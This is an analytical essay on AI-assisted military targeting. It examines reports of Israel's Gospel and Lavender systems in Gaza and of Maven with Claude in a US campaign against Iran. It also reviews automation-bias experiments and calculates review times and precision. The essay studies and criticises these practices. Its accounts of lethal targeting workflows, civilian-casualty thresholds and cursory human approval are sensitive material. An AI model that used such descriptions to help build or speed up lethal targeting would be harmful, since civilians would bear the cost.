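Official statements usually describe what the rules require, but officials have an interest in claiming that soldiers follow them. The most detailed accounts come from unnamed officers, and readers have to trust the reporter who vouches for them. Internal documents, such as logs of who approved what and when, would be better evidence than either, but neither military has published them.

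### Gospel and Lavender

Israeli analysts in Gaza have worked with a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other objects, and one called Lavender, which concerns people. Gospel is the less disputed of the two. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says it first used Gospel operationally in 2021. By its account, the tool combines separate datasets and suggests objects that are more likely to have a link to an armed group, and an analyst then researches them. The military's website had made a bolder claim in November 2023, describing Gospel as a way "to produce targets at a fast pace", in a translation quoted by The Washington Times (2024). An unnamed former intelligence officer called the result "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation.

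Nearly everything the public knows about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972, a magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of AI targeting. They told him that Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored each person from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Changing phones every few months, moving house often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score.

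Human Rights Watch (2024), which drew partly on Israeli military material, describes the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give the program records of people the army already believes are militants, and records of a much larger group about whom it has no firm view. The program learns which patterns are more common in the first group and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble it. The larger group includes both civilians and undiscovered militants, and nobody has labelled which are which. Engineers therefore can't calculate the false alarm rate from the training data alone. They have to check a sample of the results by hand or use an outside estimate of how many militants there are.

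The labels for the known militants may have been wrong too. One officer, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, told Abraham that the team applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, such as civil defence workers. Civil defence workers phone colleagues at odd hours and go where bombs have fallen. A program that has learned to treat this pattern as a sign of militancy will give high scores to other people who behave the same way, including some who have never worked for Hamas.

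The number of suspects also depended on the threshold. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, but the officers said the total kept changing with the definition of an operative. One said that on days when they ran short of people with high enough scores, they attacked at a lower threshold, while superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. Another said he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. If these accounts are right, relatively junior officers were trying to fill a quota when they made a choice that affected thousands of people.

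### Twenty seconds per person

Before the war, the officers said, the army reserved the category of "human target" for senior commanders, and staff spent a long time confirming each person's role and address. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. They no longer had to check why Lavender had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

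The only remaining check was that the target was a man, since the armed groups' military wings have no women in them. One officer said that he normally spent about 20 seconds on this check and did dozens a day, and he called his own contribution a rubber stamp. Another, identified as B., said in a passage quoted by Common Dreams that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds". Listening to a recorded voice was enough. This check catches a woman who has been using a militant's old phone, but not a man who has been using one. It also misses a policeman, or a man who happens to share a militant's name and nickname, and the officers said that Lavender made both kinds of error.

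The 10% error rate implies that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, but the true rate is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%. More seriously, the army measured the rate at one threshold and, according to the officers, then used others. Suppose 20,000 people scored above the tested threshold and 90% of them were militants. If officers lowered the threshold and added another 17,000 people, of whom only 60% were militants, 8,800 people on the list, or 24%, would be wrongly marked, but the quoted rate would still be 10%. The sample also counted affiliation with Hamas as a correct answer, so a loose definition of membership would have made the tool look more accurate than it was.

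Other software tracked the people on the list. One system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a target came home, and the air force often bombed him there. Officers said that hours could pass between the alert and the strike, and that sometimes the man had left by then and the bomb killed only his family.

Two of the officers said that in the early weeks the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, and that on several occasions it accepted more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. They also said that a program estimated how many people were in a house by taking the pre-war number of residents and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had fled. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents counted as holding five. But families mostly leave or stay together, so the real number was more likely to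 be ten or none. The high limits on civilian deaths also make a mistaken identification much worse. An officer who weighs the lives of fifteen neighbours against killing a militant is at least attempting the judgment that the law requires, but if the man is a civil defence worker, the strike offers no military advantage to weigh against those deaths.

Many outlets repeated the figures. The Guardian published the same officers' accounts, Longreads (2024) ran an extract, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) based an opinion column on them. These pieces don't independently confirm the figures, because they all rely on the same six officers. The Washington Times cautioned that Abraham is not a dispassionate observer. Still, the officers were describing their own work and, to some extent, incriminating themselves.

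### The Israeli military's account

The IDF says an intelligence analyst always identifies the target, under a standard procedure that all intelligence officers must follow. The analyst must independently examine the basis for a suggestion from Gospel, and an authorised intelligence officer must then approve the identification. An operational commander, advised by other specialists, decides whether to strike. Each strike needs its own assessment of expected military advantage and civilian harm, and the rules forbid approving strikes by category.

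The military and the officers give conflicting accounts of Lavender. The military calls it a database that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups, and says that an entry in it is not enough to make someone a target. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. According to Abraham, who obtained the slides, the officer described a tool that learns from known Hamas members, ranks other people by their similarity to them and applies a threshold. He also insisted that people make the final decisions. The slides are the closest thing to an internal document in this case. The tool he described matches the officers' account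 of Lavender, but it could conceivably have been a different one.

In parts of its denial, the military answers an allegation that Abraham did not make. It denies that its systems "autonomously select strike targets", but his witnesses said that a person approved each target and added almost nothing by doing so. Both statements could be true. The military's published account, last updated in October 2026, also describes the regulations now in force, whereas the officers described a few weeks in the autumn of 2023. A wartime order could have relaxed the procedure for targeting junior operatives, or officers under pressure could have ignored it. The military told the Guardian that its legal policy on who counts as a lawful target had not changed during the war, but that statement doesn't show how thoroughly anyone checked the targets.

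Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) says the military does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. It also reports the view of two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, that tools like Lavender serve only a "very preliminary" part of the process, with more careful work afterwards. If so, a 20-second look at an early stage might be harmless. But the officers said they authorised bombings after that look, which makes later checks seem unlikely. An outsider can't rule out that a commander or lawyer sometimes made a further check that these officers never saw.

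The November 2023 post on Gospel gave the goal as "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the identification a person makes. Engineers could reach that goal by improving the recommendations, but they could also reach it if analysts simply stopped disagreeing. A unit that measures its success by the rate of agreement will treat an analyst's refusal as a defect, although it may be the most useful information the engineers get.

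### Maven in the Iran campaign

The American military relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that brings satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports into one display. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relayed a Washington Post report based on unnamed sources. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, put the total at 13,000 after a month. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled into 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. O'Connor's total averages about 430 a day, which agrees reasonably well with the CSIS estimate.

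The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds, but officers could have had longer to decide on each one, because several can work in parallel and planners can approve fixed sites such as airfields weeks before a war. Unnamed sources told the Post that during preparations for the strikes, Maven and Anthropic's model Claude generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The first day's total was about a thousand, so people or older files presumably supplied many of the others. Time pressure was probably worse later, when the prepared list ran down and more of the targets were new.

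Claude's share of the work is unclear. Newsmax reported that it let users question Maven in ordinary language, which opened the system to many more people. The Post's sources said Maven and Claude together proposed and ranked targets, but did not separate the language model's work from the image detectors'. The difference matters to the officer approving a target. A detector typically errs by misreading an image, which a second look may reveal, while a language model can write a fluent summary of evidence that does not exist. The sources also said the system analysed the results of strikes. If the same software proposes a target and later assesses the attack, a wrong assumption about a building could go unnoticed at both steps.

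The best public evidence on who approved the strikes is a video statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, which ran the campaign. In remarks carried by Newswav, he said AI tools help leaders sift data and decide faster, but "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His statement doesn't specify which humans, at what rank, or whether one decision could cover a whole list of targets.

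In written testimony to a House subcommittee in May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the software had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours, and that the number of users had quadrupled (Stanley, 2026). In a video that Palantir posted in March, he showed how a detected object enters a "workflow" for leaders to consider. KTVZ reported that staff had previously done this in eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand. Maven also gives the commander options based on the available aircraft and weapons.

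None of this proves that anyone shortened the review of individual targets. Copying coordinates between nine systems wastes time and introduces typing errors, and ending it could leave analysts more time to think. But Stanley's measure is coordination time, which the Pentagon chose to advertise. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth mentioned "targeting cycles" when he listed AI's advantages for senators in April. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Newsmax how Maven had performed in the war.

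### The hearing on speed

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI in Washington on 16 September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Those who addressed approval and speed included Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

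"Authenticate" describes the problem better than "approve", because an officer can approve a strike in a second without establishing that the building has been correctly identified. To authenticate the target, she needs evidence from another source. That might mean flying a drone over the building or calling someone who knows the street, and a faster computer doesn't speed up either one.

The other two witnesses were Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had objected in June that militaries were bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh civilian harm. Feldstein objects partly on strategic grounds. He told O'Connor in November that commanders use these systems to generate as many potential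 high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, that weakens the usual military excuse for a hurried review, which is that delay would lose the war.

The hearing produced more warnings and arguments than new facts about how officers had approved strikes. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's witness list includes nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, and the evidence on Gaza in the hearing record was Abraham's article. The record also includes a joint statement from June, published by Amnesty International as *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, made a similar complaint in October, telling reporters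 that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making", according to dpa-AFX, but he too offered no measurement of this.

A bill introduced in July by two Democrats and a Republican would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The requirement is sensible, but "non-AI source" will be difficult to define. For example, it is unclear whether an informant's report still qualifies after a language model has translated and summarised it. The bill would also subject lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and the "or" would let a commander choose the loosest of the three.

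### What the approver saw, and how often they refused

The table puts the same questions to each account.

| Question | Gaza: unnamed officers in Abraham | Gaza: official account by the IDF | Iran: American officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the approver see? | A name from the list, and enough to tell that the target was male | Analysts see the suggestion and its sources; commanders also get legal and operational advice | In a demonstration, a detected object and options for striking it |
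| How long did they have? | About 20 seconds | No figure | No figure for a single target |
| Could they reach the evidence? | They had no duty to look at it | Analysts must examine it independently | Not public |
| How often did they refuse? | No figure; a male target normally passed | No figure | No figure |
| Did anyone record refusals? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The last two rows matter most for judging whether approval works, and they are empty. A refusal rate alone would not be enough. A reviewer who rejects 5% of nominations may be doing fine if the software is right 95% of the time. With the hypothetical detector described earlier, a careful reviewer would reject 73% of nominations, so a 5% refusal rate would mean that nearly all the mistakes were getting through. Outsiders would also need the software's precision and some sign of whether the refusals were right.

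One public report describes something like a refusal. The American military reportedly aborted an interdiction mission after its Pacific special operations command had circulated false information generated by AI. Three senators cited the mission in a letter about AI failures, which also concerned the strike on a school in Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the senators' material did not independently establish the incidents. If the report is accurate, somebody caught the mistake, and an account of how they did so would be more useful to other units than another assurance that humans are in charge.

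More interviews would not fill the gaps. Officers can describe their own work and perhaps their unit's, but they don't know what share of all strikes it covered or what a lawyer in another office did. A general can state the rule, but the word "always" in a video does not show that 13,000 decisions followed it. Workflow software could record when an officer opened a nomination, which images she looked at and when she decided. If such logs exist, an inspector with the right clearance could compare them with the official account. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still drawing up questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about its use of AI in targeting and its protections against civilian harm.

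### The hours that review takes

The detector from the earlier example produces 670 nominations. At 20 seconds each, one person can review them in 3 hours and 43 minutes. At 15 minutes each, the review takes about 168 hours, which is a month of full-time work.

| Time per nomination | Total hours | Reviewers needed to finish in one eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 3.7 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 11.2 | 2 |
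| 5 minutes | 55.8 | 7 |
| 15 minutes | 167.5 | 21 |

The average time available to review each nomination is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of nominations. Five reviewers on an eight-hour shift have 2,400 minutes between them, or about 3.6 minutes per nomination if the list has 670. If the commander lowers the threshold for nomination and the list doubles, they have 1.8 minutes. Reviews can become careless this way without anyone ordering it. The commander sets the review time when she decides the number of reviewers and the length of the list, whether or not she realizes it.

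Careful review would have been feasible in both wars. At 15 minutes per target, reviewing 300 to 500 targets a day takes 75 to 125 hours, or a day's work for 10 to 16 people. Those figures count only targets struck, and reviewers would also have to read the nominations they reject. If 27% of nominations are real targets, finding 300 means reviewing about 1,100, a day's work for 35 people. At 15 minutes per name, 100 analysts could have reviewed Lavender's 37,000 names in less than 12 working days. At 20 seconds per name, the whole list takes about 206 hours of work.

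Fifteen minutes is an invented figure and may be far too short to decide whether a man belongs to an armed group. Analysts who speak the language and know the district are also scarce, especially in the first weeks of a war. But the calculation makes it hard to blame 20-second reviews on the amount of data, because an army that can fly hundreds of bombing missions can usually find a few dozen more reviewers or wait a week.

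Extra staff help less with moving targets. Twenty-one reviewers can get through a long list of targets in a day, but if a missile launcher will drive away in 10 minutes, a 15-minute check is too slow however many people are on duty. A commander can then accept a shorter check, limit strikes to places where a mistake would harm few people, or let some launchers go.

A second reviewer can be worth the extra hours. The imaginary reviewer who catches nine in ten wrong nominations still passes 49 of them, along with the 180 real targets. If a colleague spends 15 minutes on each of those 229 and also catches nine in ten of the mistakes, about 5 wrong targets remain after 57 more hours of work. This assumes that the two reviewers make different mistakes. If both read the same summary on the same screen, the second is likely to miss what the first missed, and the extra hours will remove few wrong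 targets.

### The case that AI improves the checking

Supporters of these systems think critics compare them with an ideal analyst, when real analysts misread images, forget reports and, under the old arrangement, also mistyped coordinates. The IDF claims its tools make mistakes less likely by showing analysts the most recent and relevant intelligence. According to Task & Purpose, Joseph Votel, a retired American general, favours AI in target selection because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people can. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told the same outlet that the distinction to watch is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

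This argument is plausible because software could help with the checking. It could compare every nomination with the no-strike list, show last week's photograph beside the one from three years ago, and search for evidence against the nomination, which a tired analyst may skip. If this help lets a reviewer do 15 minutes of checking in five, the 670 nominations would take 56 hours instead of 168, with no loss of care. But the commander has to keep the list at 670. If she uses the time saved to triple the number of nominations, the staff are as busy as before and, with the same precision, three times as many wrong targets get through. Feldstein's remark about maximising the number of targets suggests that armed forces are tempted to use the time this way.

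Deptula's distinction is sound in principle, but Lavender shows that it may settle little. By the officers' account, a person authorised every bombing, so the software only supported them, yet its output decided nearly every case. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* says that AI can speed up the kill chain, but that analysts must still know when to question its recommendations. They can do this only if they have time and can see the evidence.

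Public evidence that AI has reduced harm in real operations is thin. During a 2019 raid at Barisha in Syria, Maven flagged a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, according to an Intercept account summarised in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). The case shows that software can detect things people overlook, but detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it.

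Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017. Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to American forces in the two years before that date and 153 in the two years after, as Banner and Backbone relayed. Documented civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 0.39 to 0.52 per strike. In the same period, the US government also loosened its targeting rules, declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Any of these changes could explain the rise, so the figures can't show that Maven made the strikes more dangerous. The changes could also have hidden a modest improvement from Maven.

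## Experiments and surveys on people who review machine advice

Neither the Israeli nor the American military has published how often its officers reject a proposed target, or how often those rejections are correct. Experimenters can measure both because they design the test cases and know which targets are real. When a machine contradicts a correct judgment in these experiments, people give up that judgment in anywhere from under a tenth of cases to about two-thirds. Much of this variation probably comes from how busy people were, how good they were at the task and what they could check.

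### Bias and reasonable reliance

Strictly defined, automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes two resulting errors. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it against other information they have, or despite contradictory information. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine failed to detect it. An officer makes a commission error if she approves a strike on a "missile launcher" when the photograph in front of her shows a lorry. She makes an omission error if she overlooks a real launcher in the same photograph because the software did not flag it.

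Following advice that turns out to be wrong is not always bias. Suppose the software has been right in 95 of the last 100 similar cases and the officer knows nothing else about the target. If she believes the software, she will be wrong about one time in twenty, which is less often than if she guessed. She may still decide that one in twenty is too many for a strike. Her reliance becomes a bias when she has better evidence, such as a clearer photograph, and does not look at it.

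People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting good advice in favour of their own worse judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

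Kahn and colleagues also distinguish bias from obedience. If staff follow army procedures that call for more trust in software than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures. On that view, the reported 20-second reviews in Gaza may reflect what the army permitted more than the officers' psychology. Kahn and colleagues think, however, that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

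### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, the cadets played ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each answer. In most of these rounds, after giving an answer, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

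The comparison group was 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from a sample of about 9,000 adults in nine countries who had taken the same test for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the civilians followed wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%.

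These percentages are low partly because they appear to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The civilians played five easier rounds each, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 rounds, close to the 1,592 in the comparison. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 18.2% for the civilians and 8.3% for the cadets.

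The same denominator also undermines the finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but random advice would do that in only about half of the 1,580 rounds. They also count people as following advice only if they switched answers. A cadet who recognised the aircraft, saw that the AI agreed and kept his answer therefore seems to count as rejecting correct advice. If so, most of these rejections came from people who were right from the start, and the 45% is poor evidence that cadets distrust good advice.

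The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is more convincing, though its cause is unclear. They averaged 77% in the practice rounds, while the civilians averaged 52%, barely better than chance. Civilians who were guessing had little to lose by switching to the machine's answer. But the cadets still resisted wrong advice more after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill at the task may not explain all of the difference. Military training and lessons on AI might have helped the cadets, but they also took the test three years after the civilians, and all of them had chosen an army career.

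In the full sample, Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were the most easily swayed. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners. But the differences are small, and the figures include switches to correct advice, so they measure reliance rather than bias. Still, they give some reason to worry about very short training courses.

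### Random advice and false alarms

People deferred to the machine much more often when they had only their memory to rely on. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed participants eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, although nobody told the participants this. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong.

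When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and the 423 people in the second, which was online, did so 67.3% of the time. In the online experiment, participants' first answers were right in 65% of rounds, but after the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 41.3%, worse than chance. Because there were only two possible answers and the robot disagreed at random, it was wrong in about 65% of its disagreements. Participants who always gave way would have scored about 35%.

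By the strict definition, not all of this deference was bias. The participants could not look at the symbol again, and those who reversed had rated their confidence at only about 50 out of 100. They also thought the robot was better at the task than they were, rating it 3.8 out of 5 on average and themselves 2.9. Given that belief, it made sense to switch. Their mistake was to believe it without any evidence of the robot's performance. The robot agreed with them in about six of the twelve rounds, but even a robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed in only seven or eight, so they had little chance to judge its accuracy during the experiment. Analysts who never find out what a building was have similarly little chance to judge the accuracy of their system.

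Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, tracking a moving circle with a joystick, reporting when they passed certain points on a map and responding to gauges. Half had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The experimenters told this group that the aid was fallible but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six, and participants could have caught every error by checking the gauges and map.

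Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, while those without it overlooked 3% of them. The aided students also obeyed about 65% of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught the errors by checking a gauge. Yet Skitka reports that they did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was right on the other 88 events. A force could reasonably adopt an aid like this for checking fuel levels, but average accuracy is a poor guide to targeting, where hitting the wrong house does far more harm than failing to notice a lorry.

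| Experiment | People | Could they check the advice? | Share of advice that was wrong | How often they gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 40 students with the aid | Yes, on gauges and a map | 6 events in 100 | Obeyed about 65% of wrong instructions |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 135 people in a laboratory | Only from memory | About half | Reversed after 58% of disagreements |
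| Holbrook and colleagues, second experiment | 423 people online | Only from memory | About half | Reversed after 67% of disagreements |
| Kahn and colleagues | 702 young civilians | Yes, in the easier rounds | About half | Switched in 18% of rounds with wrong advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Yes, in the easier rounds | About half | Switched in 8% of rounds with wrong advice |

The results in the last column can't be compared directly, because the studies count different things. Kahn and colleagues, for instance, include rounds in which wrong advice matched an answer that was already wrong. The conditions also differed. Skitka's students were using a joystick at the same time and had an aid that was usually right, while the cadets had one task and advice that was wrong half the time. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found more automation-bias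 errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a detector may therefore make the people who review its output less careful.

### What soldiers say about trusting AI

Surveys of officers suggest more caution than most of these experiments do. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. It was a conjoint survey, which randomly varies the features of imaginary systems and uses the answers to work out which features raise trust. Officers trusted AI more if it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, stayed under some human control or was subject to international oversight.

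In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024; also published by the Modern War Institute) reports that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a major power. He varied nine attributes, covering how forces use the technology, with what outcomes and under what oversight. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warns that officers may approve systems they do not trust. A commander therefore cannot treat an officer's scepticism as a safeguard.

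People's answers about trust can be a poor guide to their behavior. Aviation Today describes a flight simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning from the computer. The experimenters had reminded them before the flight that they could check five other indicators. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a warning was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire.

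The aircraft-recognition tests show a similar gap. Cadets and civilians had almost the same average score for trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. General beliefs about AI did not predict who would make this error. Opinions about a particular machine may be better predictors, since an officer who distrusts AI in general may still trust a program she uses every day. Holbrook and colleagues found that people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers.

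People may also be unable to tell how much advice has influenced them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a machine could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who agreed with the machine gave reasons of their own, such as saving more lives, but their comments don't show whether they reached that view alone or found the reasons after reading the advice. A record of an officer's answer before and after she sees the software's advice would be better evidence of its influence than a questionnaire or an interview.

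### Civilians as stand-ins for trained staff

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect the public to do the task differently. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft than even educated people of their own age and followed wrong advice less often, which counts against this argument.

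Military personnel can still defer to faulty machines, however. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were trained professionals, and trained crews have deferred to faulty systems in war, as in the Patriot missile losses of 2003. The cadets are also imperfect substitutes for targeting officers. They were about 22 years old and volunteered for a short survey in return for a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed it.

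The experiments show that people can defer to a machine against good evidence, even when they have been warned that it makes mistakes. They can't be used to estimate how often reviewers in a military headquarters would err. An intelligence officer may know the district and have months of experience with the software, which could help her recognize its faults or make her complacent about them. She may also be exhausted and under pressure from a superior to produce more targets. Holbrook and colleagues do not claim that their task resembles real threat identification, and they recommend testing soldiers and police in more realistic conditions.

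The advice in these experiments was also very simple, usually a label or a short remark. A language model can give an officer three fluent paragraphs, with apparent sources, on why a warehouse is an arms depot. That might help her find a weak point in the case, or it might persuade her not to look for one. We can't tell from experiments with aircraft silhouettes which is more likely.

### Which remedies work

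Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who used a similar simulator alone or in pairs. With ordinary instructions, they followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong prompts. With an order to verify every prompt, the average was 3.31, a difference too small to be reliable. When trainers explained the two errors and how to avoid them, the average fell to 2.59, still 43% of the wrong prompts. Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt had no detectable effect. None of these remedies reduced omission errors.

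There is therefore some evidence that specific training helps, at least with commission errors, but very little that general reminders to be careful do. The cadets' results are compatible with a benefit from longer training, but Kahn and colleagues did not randomly assign people to West Point, so they cannot show that the training caused those results.

Kahn and colleagues, summarising a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that the best designs make people engage with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or demand too much thought can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. For example, a highlighted shape on a photograph might help an analyst notice that the "launcher" has a crane's arm, while a list of reasons she cannot check may only make the nomination look more thorough.

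Displayed confidence also helps only if it tracks accuracy. The cadets switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the young civilians. It had no connection with accuracy in the experiment, so it made the cadets more receptive to bad advice as well as good. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and it is sensible to listen more to a tested adviser. But a "94% confidence" beside a target could also make people more receptive to bad advice if nobody has checked such scores against real outcomes.

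Requiring people to decide before they see the advice, a popular proposal, is not enough by itself. Participants in the aircraft tests and in both of Holbrook's experiments answered first, and many still deferred to the advice. None of these studies had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may have helped somewhat. Holbrook and colleagues cite research on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance. In a headquarters, deciding first has the further advantage of leaving a record of how often the software changes an officer's mind.

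An officer who has used the software for months may not judge independently, even when answering before seeing its advice. According to *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the experimenters took it away. The errors did not fade over successive trials, and they spread to ambiguous cases. A reviewer who has spent a year with a detector that mistakes cranes for launchers may make the same mistake without it.

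In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member did not reduce either error, but the experiment did not test an independent reviewer. Both students watched the same screen, and the co-pilot had to solve multiplication problems at the same time. A second analyst who has different evidence and does not know the first analyst's decision might do better.

More time helps only if people can use it to learn something. Holbrook's participants could think for as long as they liked, but they could no longer see the symbol they needed. The aircraft tests can't isolate the effect of time, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this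 ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. A targeting officer can also spend longer on doubtful nominations, but she still has to verify the ones that look easy, because each may end in a strike.

### What a reviewer adds to the detector

The detector from the earlier example produces 670 nominations, 180 right and 490 wrong. If a reviewer approves 90% of the right nominations and 30% of the wrong ones, she approves 162 right nominations and 147 wrong ones, and precision rises from 27% to 52%.

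In general,

precision after review = (R × a) / (R × a + W × w)

where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong nominations, and a and w are the shares of each that the reviewer approves. The ratio of a to w determines how much she adds. Before the review there are 180 right nominations to 490 wrong ones, or about 0.37 to one. This reviewer is three times as likely to approve a right nomination as a wrong one, so she triples that figure to 1.1. A reviewer who approves both at the same rate adds nothing, however many nominations she rejects.

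| Review | Real targets approved | Mistakes approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Approves half at random | 90 | 245 | 27% |
| One reviewer | 162 | 147 | 52% |
| Two independent reviewers who must both approve | 146 | 44 | 77% |
| Two reviewers, where half of the first one's mistakes also fool the second | 146 | 74 | 66% |

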